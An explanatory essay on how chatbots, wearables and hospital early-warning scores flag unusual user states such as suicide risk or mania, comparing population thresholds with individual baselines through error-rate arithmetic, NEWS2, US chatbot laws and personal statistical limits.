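# Individual Baselines and Population Thresholds in AI Detection of Unusual User States

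## What it means to flag an unusual user state

A growing number of computer systems monitor people for signs of trouble. Chatbots such as ChatGPT scan conversations for talk of suicide, delusion or planned violence. Research apps use sleep and heart-rate data from a wristband to detect worsening depression, and hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's pulse or breathing becomes abnormal. Each system is designed to detect a *user state*, a temporary condition such as crisis, mania or intoxication that must be inferred from what the system can observe. A *flag* is the system's decision that a user's state calls for a different response of any kind.

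"Unusual" can mean unusual for people in general or unusual for a particular person. Designers who care about the first use a *population threshold*, a cut-off that applies to everyone, or to everyone in a broad group, regardless of personal history. Detecting change in a person requires an *individual baseline*, a summary of earlier observations of that person that the system compares with new ones. Much of the disagreement in this field is over which to use, and whether to keep the history that a baseline requires.

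### From observation to response

Detectors of this kind collect observations, turn them into a score, and raise a flag if the score crosses a threshold. The flag then leads to some action that affects the user.

In *An Explainable Anomaly Detection Framework for Monitoring Depression and Anxiety*, Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2025) built a detector from daily Fitbit data on sleep, steps and resting heart rate. One person may normally walk 10,000 steps a day and another 3,000, so the researchers rescaled each measure to the wearer's own average and spread. They then trained a neural network, using only data from healthy periods, to compress a week of data and rebuild it. The score was the mismatch between the rebuilt week and the real one, with a larger mismatch indicating a more unusual week. Their best threshold was the 95th percentile of the mismatches in healthy data that they had held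 back from training.

The detector caught 88% of the episodes in which depression or anxiety got markedly worse, and 73% of its flags were correct. The scoring was lenient, though, because an episode counted as caught if the network flagged a single seven-day window in the five weeks around a bad questionnaire result. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile also meant that about one healthy window in twenty would be falsely flagged. In one example the researchers examined, a few days of disturbed sleep were enough to trigger a flag.

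Detection from text works the same way. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector in Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. A fast classifier picks out any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks those messages and discards the ones picked by mistake. If the model confirms a risk, the system shows a banner with crisis lines and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

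OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a longer process that includes human review. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and other automated tools flag material, which trained staff then read in context and either dismiss or escalate. As a final step, OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents or the police.

### Two users, one message

Suppose Ana and Ben each send a chatbot the same message late one night, saying they can't see the point of going on like this. Ana has sent messages like this most weeks for two years. Ben has only ever asked for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

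A population threshold applied to that line flags both Ana and Ben or neither, while an individual baseline flags only Ben. Which result is better depends on facts that aren't in the line. Ana may just have a gloomy writing style, or she may have been in danger for two years. Ben may be at the start of a crisis, or he may be pasting in dialogue from a play.

Flagging an unusual state can mean that the state is dangerous or that the user has changed, and a detector that measures one can appear to measure the other. Individual baselines are attractive because change is often evidence of danger, but either can occur without the other.

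A user's history helps to detect change, but sometimes it is also needed to judge the danger at all. Stamatis and colleagues report a user who had set up a private code of shapes and colours, in which black stood for thinking intensely about self-harm or suicide and red for being about to act. When the user later sent only the symbols, the safety classifier did not react, because nothing in the messages was explicit. The chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources. OpenAI describes a similar problem with violence, where a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern within a long conversation or across several.

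### Counting the errors

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a flag on someone who is not in the state, and a *miss* is a failure to flag someone who is. Three rates describe how often these happen:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of people in the state whom the system flags. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- *Specificity* is the share of people not in the state whom the system leaves alone.
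- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct. Machine-learning papers call it precision.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and costs specificity, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better score improves both.

Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to audit Ash, and checked the model by having clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing which ones it had flagged. The clinicians found suicide or self-harm content in 6. The model had flagged 11, including all 6. That gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% (it did not flag 589 of the 594 other conversations) and a positive predictive value of 55%. Because there were only six cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 54%.

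Published figures often lack the information needed to calculate these rates. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents with 450 prompts and triggered only two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings. The system may well have missed many cases, but its sensitivity depends on how many of the 450 prompts warranted an alert. Figures on referrals to law enforcement have a similar gap. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that there is no comparison figure. The count alone also doesn't show how many referrals were correct.

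### Why most flags on a rare state are wrong

The states in question are rare, which makes a detector less reliable than most people expect. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share of 1,000,000 users were in such a state, 700 people would be in it and 999,300 would not.

A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 630 of the 700 users in the unusual state. It would also flag 1% of the 999,300 users who are not, which is 9,993 people. About 6% of the 10,623 flags would be correct.

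| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| 100% | 99% | 700 | 9,993 | 6.5% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 38.7% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 improves the accuracy of flags much more than perfect sensitivity would, but most flags are still wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

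This is a reason to be wary of accuracy figures from test sets where crises are common. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a positive predictive value of 87.5% for suicide risk in text, with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. Its error counts imply that about one test item in seven was a suicide case. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 3% of flags would be correct in the population of a million.

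Flags are also more often correct in groups where the outcome is more common. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* gives the example of an algorithm that is 6 to 10 times as likely to flag a person who goes on to the outcome as one who does not. When it predicts suicide within a year in the general population, at most 0.1% of its flags are correct. When it predicts repeated self-harm among people leaving hospital after self-harm, 53% to 66% are correct. These examples differ in outcome as well as group, and forecasting over a year is harder than recognising a crisis in someone's present words. But the same arithmetic applies to recognising a crisis, which is one reason to know a person's past, since the same score indicates a higher risk in someone known to have had an earlier crisis.

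A detector that runs every week will probably repeat its errors on the same people. If it misclassifies Ana's ordinary style this week, it will do so again next week, so the 9,993 weekly false alarms could largely affect the same users each time. If errors fell at random instead, a healthy user would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### What a flag sets off

Whether 6% is a bad figure depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag makes the chatbot's reply a little gentler, 16 people get a slightly odd answer for every person it helps. The same ratio is very hard to defend if a flag sends police to the door.

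*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. At a 20% risk, there are four needless biopsies for every cancer found, so by choosing that threshold he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. In general, if a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 1/(R + 1).

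An example with invented weights illustrates how much the break-even probability can vary with the response. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded gentle reply, 20 times as bad as a mistaken call to a relative, and twice as bad as a mistaken police visit. The break-even probabilities are then about 0.1%, 5% and 33%. A detector whose flags are right 6% of the time is well above the first, just above the second and far below the third. At 39% it exceeds all three, but that figure is an average over all flags, and people whose scores are just above the detector's threshold are less likely than average to be in the state.

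R also depends on how much the response helps. A miss does only as much harm as the response would have prevented, so a drastic response that does little good for someone in a real crisis needs a higher threshold for this reason too.

Companies already use different thresholds for different responses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a relative or friend as a contact. If an automated system flags talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team then reviews the case, and the contact gets a brief message, without any of the conversation, only if the reviewers see a serious safety concern. OpenAI admits that an alert may not always reflect what the person is experiencing.

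The threshold for calling the police is higher for violence towards others, and a case from Canada shows the risk of a high threshold. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told a Canadian minister in a letter that in June 2025 the company had flagged and banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. Staff considered referring the account to the police but decided that it showed no "credible and imminent planning", so it met the threshold for a ban but not for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today.

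If a person reviews each flag, a false alarm takes up only some of the reviewer's time. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents a model for grading the psychological safety of chatbots, likens its crisis flag to a smoke alarm for this reason. But the time adds up. At five minutes each, the 10,623 flags in the example would take about 885 hours, or 22 people working full time for a week, for every million users. Stamatis and colleagues ran their auditing model four times on each conversation and at first sent clinicians any conversation that it flagged at least once and the live classifier had missed. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could review, so for the next batch they required three flags out of four.

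Some psychiatrists conclude that flagging people for suicide risk is hopeless. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) revisit a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They would give every patient an adequate standard of care instead of flagging some as high-risk.

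Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) reply in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that the importance of a low positive predictive value depends on what the flag is for. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care in which safety planning and phone calls were worth their cost if as few as 0.8% of flags correctly predicted a suicide attempt. For a course of therapy, the figure was 1.7%. Their argument about false alarms is the stronger one, at least where a flag leads only to help. The cases Pokorny missed are harder to answer, because an inexpensive response does not help people the system fails to flag unless the threshold is lowered enough to include them.

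### Four positions

The arithmetic leaves open what the score should measure and whose past should count, and there are four main answers.

- **One threshold for everyone:** the system should judge Ana and Ben by the same line, because a dangerous state is dangerous however usual it is for the person in it.
- **Each person against their own past:** people's usual levels differ so much that a common line will keep misreading some of them, so the system should look for change.
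- **A combined approach:** the system should use personal history and population data together, perhaps with an *absolute limit*, a level that triggers a flag however usual it is for that person.
- **No history at all:** a record of someone's worst moments is itself a risk to them, and the system should not keep one even if it would make the flags more accurate.

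## The case for one threshold for everyone

The first argument for a population threshold is that some states are dangerous for anyone. Someone who intends to die, has a plan and has the means at hand needs help, whether they have talked this way for years or never before. In the earlier example, Ana had sent a chatbot bleak messages most weeks for two years. If this week's message named a method and a time, that history would not be a reason to wait.

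One threshold for everyone also works from a person's first conversation. A system that compares people with their own past has a *cold start*, a period when it has too little history to form a baseline, and a person may well open a chatbot for the first time because something is wrong.

A single threshold is also easier to check. Because it is the same for everyone, researchers can pool data from thousands of people and compare outcomes above and below it. An outside auditor can open a new account, type a worrying message and see the response that any other user would get. With individual baselines, the response would depend on a history that the auditor doesn't have. A single threshold also gives two people who write the same thing the same treatment, and the company can apply it without keeping a record of anyone's past crises.

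### How hospitals turn vital signs into a flag

Many hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use a common rule to spot patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current version, NEWS2, which updates a score released in 2012. Staff take six measurements and give each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from the normal adult range. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, then use the total to decide who comes to the bedside and how fast. The bands below come from the College's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

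| Measure | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation (%), Scale 1 | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Oxygen saturation (%), Scale 2 | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | ≥97 on oxygen |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
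| Pulse per minute | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | Newly confused or less than alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 35 or below | | over 35, up to 36 | over 36, up to 38 | over 38, up to 39 | over 39 | |

Suppose an alert patient takes 22 breaths a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 95% on ordinary air, a systolic blood pressure of 105, a pulse of 112 and a temperature of 38.4°C. No single reading is extreme, but the points add up to 7, which calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute team nurse. If the total is 1 to 4, a nurse decides whether to do more.

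Members of the group that designed the original score tested it on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 admissions to a UK hospital. It predicted cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within 24 hours better than 33 other warning scores, and it needed the fewest alerts for each bad outcome. About 5% of patients in a typical admissions unit would reach a score of 5.

The score's designers did that evaluation themselves, but other groups have since found that the score predicts deterioration in several countries and settings. In a Scottish study, ambulance crews scored patients on the way to hospital, and the scores predicted death within 48 hours and within 30 days. Ambulance crews often don't know a patient's usual readings, so this is good evidence that a common rule can work at first contact.

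The same pooled data let the Royal College of Physicians correct a mistake. Under the original rule, a score of 3 on any one measure counted the same as a total of 5. An analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating care on these single scores would add 40% to the workload and catch only 3% more of the bad outcomes, so the college downgraded them. Such a mistake would be much harder to find if every hospital, or every patient, had a different rule.

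Under NEWS2, a nurse or doctor who is worried about a patient should call for help whatever the score. An automated detector may lack this safeguard.

### Why some patients have a second oxygen scale

The original score had a serious problem with patients in hypercapnic respiratory failure, which usually results from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Carbon dioxide builds up in their blood, and too much extra oxygen can quickly make this worse. Doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92% in these patients, well below the 96% that scores 0 on the ordinary scale.

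A patient on extra oxygen with a saturation of 90%, the level their doctors wanted, scored 3 points for low saturation and 2 for the oxygen. That was enough for an urgent review even if everything else was normal. One review might be sensible for someone so ill, but once a doctor had confirmed the lower target, nobody could adjust the chart to match it. Staff could also lower the score by giving more oxygen, which was dangerous for the patient.

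On the second scale, a saturation of 88–92% scores 0, and a high saturation on extra oxygen scores points. The patient at 90% on oxygen therefore has a total of 2, which becomes 5 if staff raise the saturation to 97%. The ordinary scale reverses these totals, giving 5 at 90% and 2 at 97%.

The evidence for this change is mostly about treatment. Hospital audits had found higher mortality when patients with COPD flare-ups received high-flow oxygen instead of carefully adjusted oxygen. The large validation studies had tested the original score, so they could not show whether the second scale predicts deterioration any better.

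### Common standards for chatbots

Chatbot companies apply the same approach to users' words. In October 2025 OpenAI described three kinds of conversation it wanted ChatGPT to recognise, estimated how common they were, and tested an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult examples of each kind.

| Kind of conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Acceptable replies, previous GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 |
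|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The suicide estimate for users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the estimate for messages includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. None of the published definitions refers to how a user normally writes. The definition of emotional reliance comes closest, because it concerns a pattern of use in which attachment to the chatbot crowds out the user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

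The test results show a large improvement in how the model replied to people in distress, but they are weaker evidence about how well it detects distress. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies and graded the replies automatically, so the results don't show how many distressed users the model overlooks or how many others it wrongly treats as distressed. The standard for an acceptable reply is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

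*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of newer models. A language model plays a patient who gradually reveals problems over up to 20 turns. Of the 200 patients, 160 are at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once, and 40 are not at risk. The researchers tested 125 configurations of 33 models on the same patients.

The benchmark's severity scale applies a population threshold to clinical risk. Risk counts as imminent if the patient has a clear intent, a plan, access to means or some other sign of immediate danger, regardless of what is usual for that patient. Nearly every model recognised risk well, and the average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk were lower, averaging 79.9 and ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. On a measure that combines the two, Anthropic's Claude Fable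 5 scored highest, at 96.11, and the weakest configuration scored 52.39.

Exploring a risk includes asking about past episodes, how the person has coped and what protects them. A chatbot that stores nothing about a user can still ask these questions, which partly answers the objection that a single threshold for everyone ignores personal history. This approach depends on the user being willing and able to answer.

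Another language model, GPT-4o, did the scoring. It matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. This comparison is unfair to the clinicians, though Vowels and colleagues conclude from it that GPT-4o applied the standard more consistently than individual clinicians did. Two clinicians who each make independent mistakes on about 5.6% of items will agree about 89.4% of the time, even though each is right 94.4% of the time. Under these simple assumptions, GPT-4o is about as reliable as one clinician, which is still good enough to be useful.

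A bigger difficulty is that the clinicians agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. Across all the risks, most disagreements about severity were between neighbouring categories, particularly high and imminent. A company would put the threshold for a drastic response, such as calling the police, at about the boundary between those two.

K-Bench also can't provide the kind of evidence that supports NEWS2. It measures whether a model handles a simulated conversation as clinicians would want, not whether the people the model would flag later come to harm. Because four in five of its patients are at risk, it can't show how many flags would be correct among ordinary users, who rarely have such risks.

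### What the law requires chatbots to detect

American state laws on companion chatbots mostly focus on what a user expresses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law does not define.

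The detection duty does not mention the user's history or changes in the user. The law sets no minimum sensitivity or limit on false alarms. From July 2027 operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but that count won't show how many were warranted or how many people the system missed. The law also requires the protocol to be published, which should be more useful to an auditor.

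Twelve states had laws of this kind by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York's was the first to take effect, in November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Connecticut and Rhode Island as also covering harm to others, and Georgia and Washington as also covering eating disorders.

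Under these laws, a user's history matters mainly when signs of crisis are repeated. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law requires operators to provide "additional intervention", which it does not define, to users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). To comply, an operator needs a record of the first referral, but that referral may be only minutes old. The law applies only to chatbots that retain information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, so every product it covers has some user history, but it doesn't require operators to compare users with their own past.

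A newer California law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, attaches a more serious consequence to the flag by requiring operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes a duty to notify parents within 12 hours of a child's account showing a substantial risk of harm. That wording leaves more room to consider a user's history than SB 243 does, because an account could show a risk through a pattern across several conversations.

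A common threshold doesn't guarantee privacy either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may process and keep sensitive mental health information to meet SB 243's detection duty, which could conflict with their obligations under privacy law.

### Harmless readings above the line, and real changes below it

The main objection to a common rule is that people differ in ways that have nothing to do with danger. A very fit person with a resting pulse of 48 and a naturally low systolic pressure of 98 scores 3 points on NEWS2 while well. A patient whose systolic pressure is usually 160 can drop to 115 without scoring any points, although a fall of that size may be the first sign of trouble.

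NEWS2 reduces the first problem by adding up several measures. Acute illness usually disturbs more than one of them, while a harmless peculiarity often affects only one or two, so the fit person stays below 5. This may also be why acting on a single extreme score added a lot of work for little benefit. Adding up measures did not protect patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, because their chronic condition scored points for both low saturation and extra oxygen, and those points alone reached the threshold.

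Adding up measures helps much less with detecting changes that don't cross the threshold. The pressure of 115 adds nothing to the total, so the problem can be detected only from the other readings.

Both errors are likely in text as well. A user who often makes dark jokes may repeatedly set off a detector that responds to words about death. Someone who normally writes long, cheerful messages may become terse and start writing at four in the morning without saying anything that counts as an expression of suicidal thoughts. SB 243's referral duty would not apply to that person. Even though a single threshold treats everyone the same, it can produce more false alarms in some groups than in others.

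One part of NEWS2 already depends on what is usual for the patient. Confusion scores 3 points only if it is new, which staff can't always know when someone arrives acutely ill. The Royal College of Physicians tells them to assume it is new until they learn otherwise. This risks a false alarm for a patient with long-standing dementia to avoid missing someone with sepsis, which is reasonable when the flag leads only to a medical review.

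### Separate thresholds for subgroups

A defender of population thresholds can accept much of this and still reject individual baselines, because a group whose normal readings differ for a known reason can have its own threshold. NEWS2's second oxygen scale works this way. The college also tells staff not to use the score for children under 16 or pregnant patients, whose bodies may respond differently to acute illness, and to use it with caution for patients with spinal cord injuries.

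It decided against going much further. It considered adding points for age but found the relationship between age and the response to illness too complex to justify an arbitrary number. It found no evidence that gender, ethnicity or obesity significantly influenced earlier warning scores. The chart also had to be simple enough for staff everywhere to use.

Putting someone in the wrong subgroup can be dangerous. A patient without hypercapnic respiratory failure whose oxygen saturation falls to 88% on ordinary air should score 3 points, but would score 0 on the second scale. The college therefore restricts the second scale to patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure confirmed by a blood gas test, and a competent clinician must record the decision to use it. The test may date from an earlier admission, so even this subgroup rule can rely on a little personal history.

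Chatbots have no equivalent of the blood gas test, so they can't verify a user's claim to be writing a crime novel or to have had passive suicidal thoughts for years. A higher threshold for people who make such claims would spare many of them false alarms, but it would also give anyone in crisis an easy way to avoid a flag. The state laws group users mainly by age, and Colorado and Georgia require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate it. But the extra protections for minors mostly concern sexual content, manipulative design and parental controls, and leave open whether minors should have a different threshold for crisis detection.

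Smaller groups also provide less evidence for setting each threshold. If 0.15% of a million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1,500 people. If a detector caught 80% of them, researchers could estimate its sensitivity at between about 78% and 82%. A subgroup of 10,000 users with the same rate would include only 15 such people in a week. Catching 12 of them is also 80%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Collecting data for longer would narrow that range if reviewers could also find the people the detector had missed.

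## The case for comparing each person with their own past

Some of the states that detectors look for are defined partly by a change from the person's usual behaviour. Hypomania, a milder form of mania, is the clearest example. For a diagnosis, DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires several days of elevated mood and extra energy. The episode must also be, in the wording of StatPearls, an online medical reference, an "unequivocal change in functioning, uncharacteristic of the person and observable by others". Four days of talking fast and sleeping five hours a night may therefore meet that criterion in someone who normally says little and sleeps eight hours, but not in someone who has always behaved that way.

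In a table of the DSM-5 criteria from the textbook publisher Macmillan, manic symptoms must "represent a noticeable change from usual behavior", and one of them is being more talkative than usual. The symptoms of a major depressive episode must also be a change from how the person functioned before.

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, has a less strict requirement for hypomania than DSM-5. The change from the person's usual range of moods and behaviour must be significant, and apparent to people who know them well. *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11* (Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler, 2020) applied both definitions to interviews with 475 people in a long-running Zurich study. It found that 48 people met the ICD-11 definition of hypomania and 15 met the DSM-5 definition, but only 10 met both. The manuals also differ in how many symptoms they require when a person is irritable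 but not elated, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the wording about change.

A chatbot without a history could ask users what is normal for them. But people with hypomania often lack insight into their condition, so their answers may be least reliable when accuracy matters most. Clinicians therefore talk to relatives and look at the course of the illness over time. A stored baseline could give a chatbot some of the same information.

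The definitional argument has limits. The manuals require a change from the person's usual state, but they also set fixed rules. For hypomania, DSM-5 requires at least three symptoms from a list and a duration of at least four days. Suicidal intent is dangerous whether or not it is new. A chatbot also has access only to what someone types, so it can't directly observe the changes in how they live that matter for a diagnosis.

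### Patterns between people and patterns within one person

The psychologist Peter Molenaar makes a broader argument that applies to any detector that learns from comparisons between people. Such comparisons show how people differ from each other, but he argues that they usually can't show how one person changes over time. In *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) base this argument on mathematical results called the ergodic theorems.

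A process is ergodic if studying many people once gives the same statistical results as studying one person many times. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains the two conditions this requires. The process must be stationary, meaning its average, spread and other statistical properties stay the same over time. It must also be homogeneous, meaning those properties are the same for everyone. Psychological processes rarely meet both conditions, because people have different usual levels and change as they learn, age and fall ill.

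In typing, for example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they tend to be more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Suppose a phone app is trained only on comparisons between people. When a user speeds up, the app will predict fewer typos and may flag the extra ones as a sign of trouble.

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) looked for this problem in six sets of repeated measurements, mostly of mood and symptoms. Averages for groups and individuals agreed fairly well, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Some relationships changed direction. *Person, Population, Mechanism* highlights the study's result on fear and avoidance. More fear always went with more avoidance in comparisons between people,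 but the link varied widely within individuals, and a few people avoided less when they were more afraid.

Biological signals can have the same problem. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study of 30 people in which the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. A rise in cortisol could be a useful warning sign for one person and useless for another.

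Replying to Fisher and colleagues in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried point out that researchers can still apply group findings to individuals after accounting for the relevant differences between them. For example, in a diary study invented by Hamaker and Schuurman, everyone becomes less anxious after a drink, yet on any given evening the people who drink more are more anxious, because their usual levels of drinking and anxiety are both higher. Subtracting each person's usual levels reveals the drop in anxiety that they all share.

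An individual baseline makes the same correction, and it works well if people differ mainly in their usual levels. It works less well if the same change means different things in different people, as with fear and avoidance. Some people sleep less when they become depressed and others sleep more, so a detector that flags only lost sleep would miss the second group even if it had an accurate baseline for each person.

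Molenaar's argument also counts against treating a person's baseline as fixed. If their habits change over time, last year's data may be a poor guide to what is normal for them now.

### From a history to a threshold

The simplest personal score is the *z-score*. It is the gap between a new reading *x* and the person's average *m*, divided by *s*, the standard deviation of that person's readings:

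*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Suppose Ana sleeps 6 hours on average with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and Ben sleeps 7.5 hours with a standard deviation of half an hour. If both sleep 5.5 hours tonight, Ana's z-score is −0.5 and Ben's is −4. A population threshold of 6 hours would flag both, and a threshold of 5 hours would flag neither.

If a healthy person's readings follow a bell curve, 95% of them have a z-score between −1.96 and 1.96. A detector that used those limits every day would raise about 18 false alarms per person per year on each measure. Limits of −3 and 3 would reduce that to about one but would miss more real changes.

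The formula treats *m* and *s* as known, when in practice a system must estimate them. Coskun (2024), in *Prediction interval*, shows how to allow for this, using invented glucose readings of 4.20, 4.23, 4.15 and 4.25 mmol/L from one person on four days. They average 4.21. Coskun takes the spread from a database of published studies, in which a healthy person's glucose typically varies by about 5% around its own average. For this person, 5% is 0.21 mmol/L. The next reading should then fall within this range 95% of the time:

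*m* ± 1.96 × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of earlier readings. The square root widens the range because an average of only a few readings is uncertain. With four readings, the square root is 1.118, so the personal range is 4.21 ± 0.46, or 3.75 to 4.67.

The population range in the same paper is 3.88 to 5.55, almost twice as wide. A reading of 5.2 is ordinary for the population but well outside this person's range, and a reading of 3.80 is ordinary for this person even though it is below the population range.

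Even so, 5.2 would be evidence of a change but would not by itself indicate disease. Doctors diagnose diabetes with a fixed limit, which for fasting glucose is 126 mg/dL (about 7.0 mmol/L). Coskun (2024) explains in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* that limits of this kind come from data on people who have the disease, which a healthy person's own history can't supply.

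The width of the 3.75 to 4.67 range comes from other people, so this range isn't purely personal either. The four readings vary by only about 1%. A range based on that spread, corrected for having so few readings, would be about 4.05 to 4.36. But four readings can easily be close together by luck. If this person's glucose really varies by 5%, the narrower range would flag almost half of their healthy readings.

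### Sudden jumps and slow changes

Sometimes the question is just whether two readings from the same person differ by more than chance. The *reference change value* is the smallest percentage difference that counts. Flatland, Baral and Freeman (2020), in *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, a guide for vets, give the formula:

RCV = *Z* × √2 × √(CV<sub>I</sub>² + CV<sub>A</sub>²)

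CV<sub>I</sub> is the within-person variation and CV<sub>A</sub> is the variation that the measuring instrument adds, both as percentages of the average. *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and √2 appears because both readings vary by chance. For a chatbot, the equivalent of instrument error would be differences in the scores a classifier gives to messages with the same meaning.

In another of Coskun's invented examples, a patient's glucose rises from 4.22 to 5.11 mmol/L in a day, an increase of 21%. The patient's ten earlier readings varied by 3.73%, which gives a reference change value of about 12% after a correction for the small number of readings. The rise is therefore larger than chance would normally produce, although both readings are within the population range. The method's weakness is that it compares only two readings, so an odd first reading can make an ordinary second one look like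 a change.

An *exponentially weighted control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, is better at detecting a small change that lasts. It keeps a running average *E* in which recent readings count most:

*E*<sub>today</sub> = λ × *x*<sub>today</sub> + (1 − λ) × *E*<sub>yesterday</sub>

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives older observations more influence. The average starts at *m*, and the system raises a flag when the average leaves the range *m* ± *L* × *s* × √(λ/(2 − λ)). The designer chooses *L*. With λ = 0.2 and *L* = 3, the limits are one standard deviation above and below *m*.

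Suppose Ben's nightly sleep drops by 45 minutes, or 1.5 of his standard deviations, and stays at that level. A rule that flags single nights with a z-score beyond 3 would take about 15 nights on average to detect the drop. Ignoring random variation, the running average falls 0.3 standard deviations below his usual level on the first night and 0.54 on the second, and crosses the limit on the fifth.

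These limits assume that one night's sleep is independent of the next. Bad nights tend to come in runs, so the chart would raise more false alarms than the formula implies unless the designer widened the limits. The designer also has to keep *m* fixed while the chart is running, or the baseline may fall along with a slow decline and hide it.

### The index of individuality

Personal comparison helps much more with some measures than with others. The *index of individuality* is a rough guide to which ones:

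index = within-person variation / between-person variation

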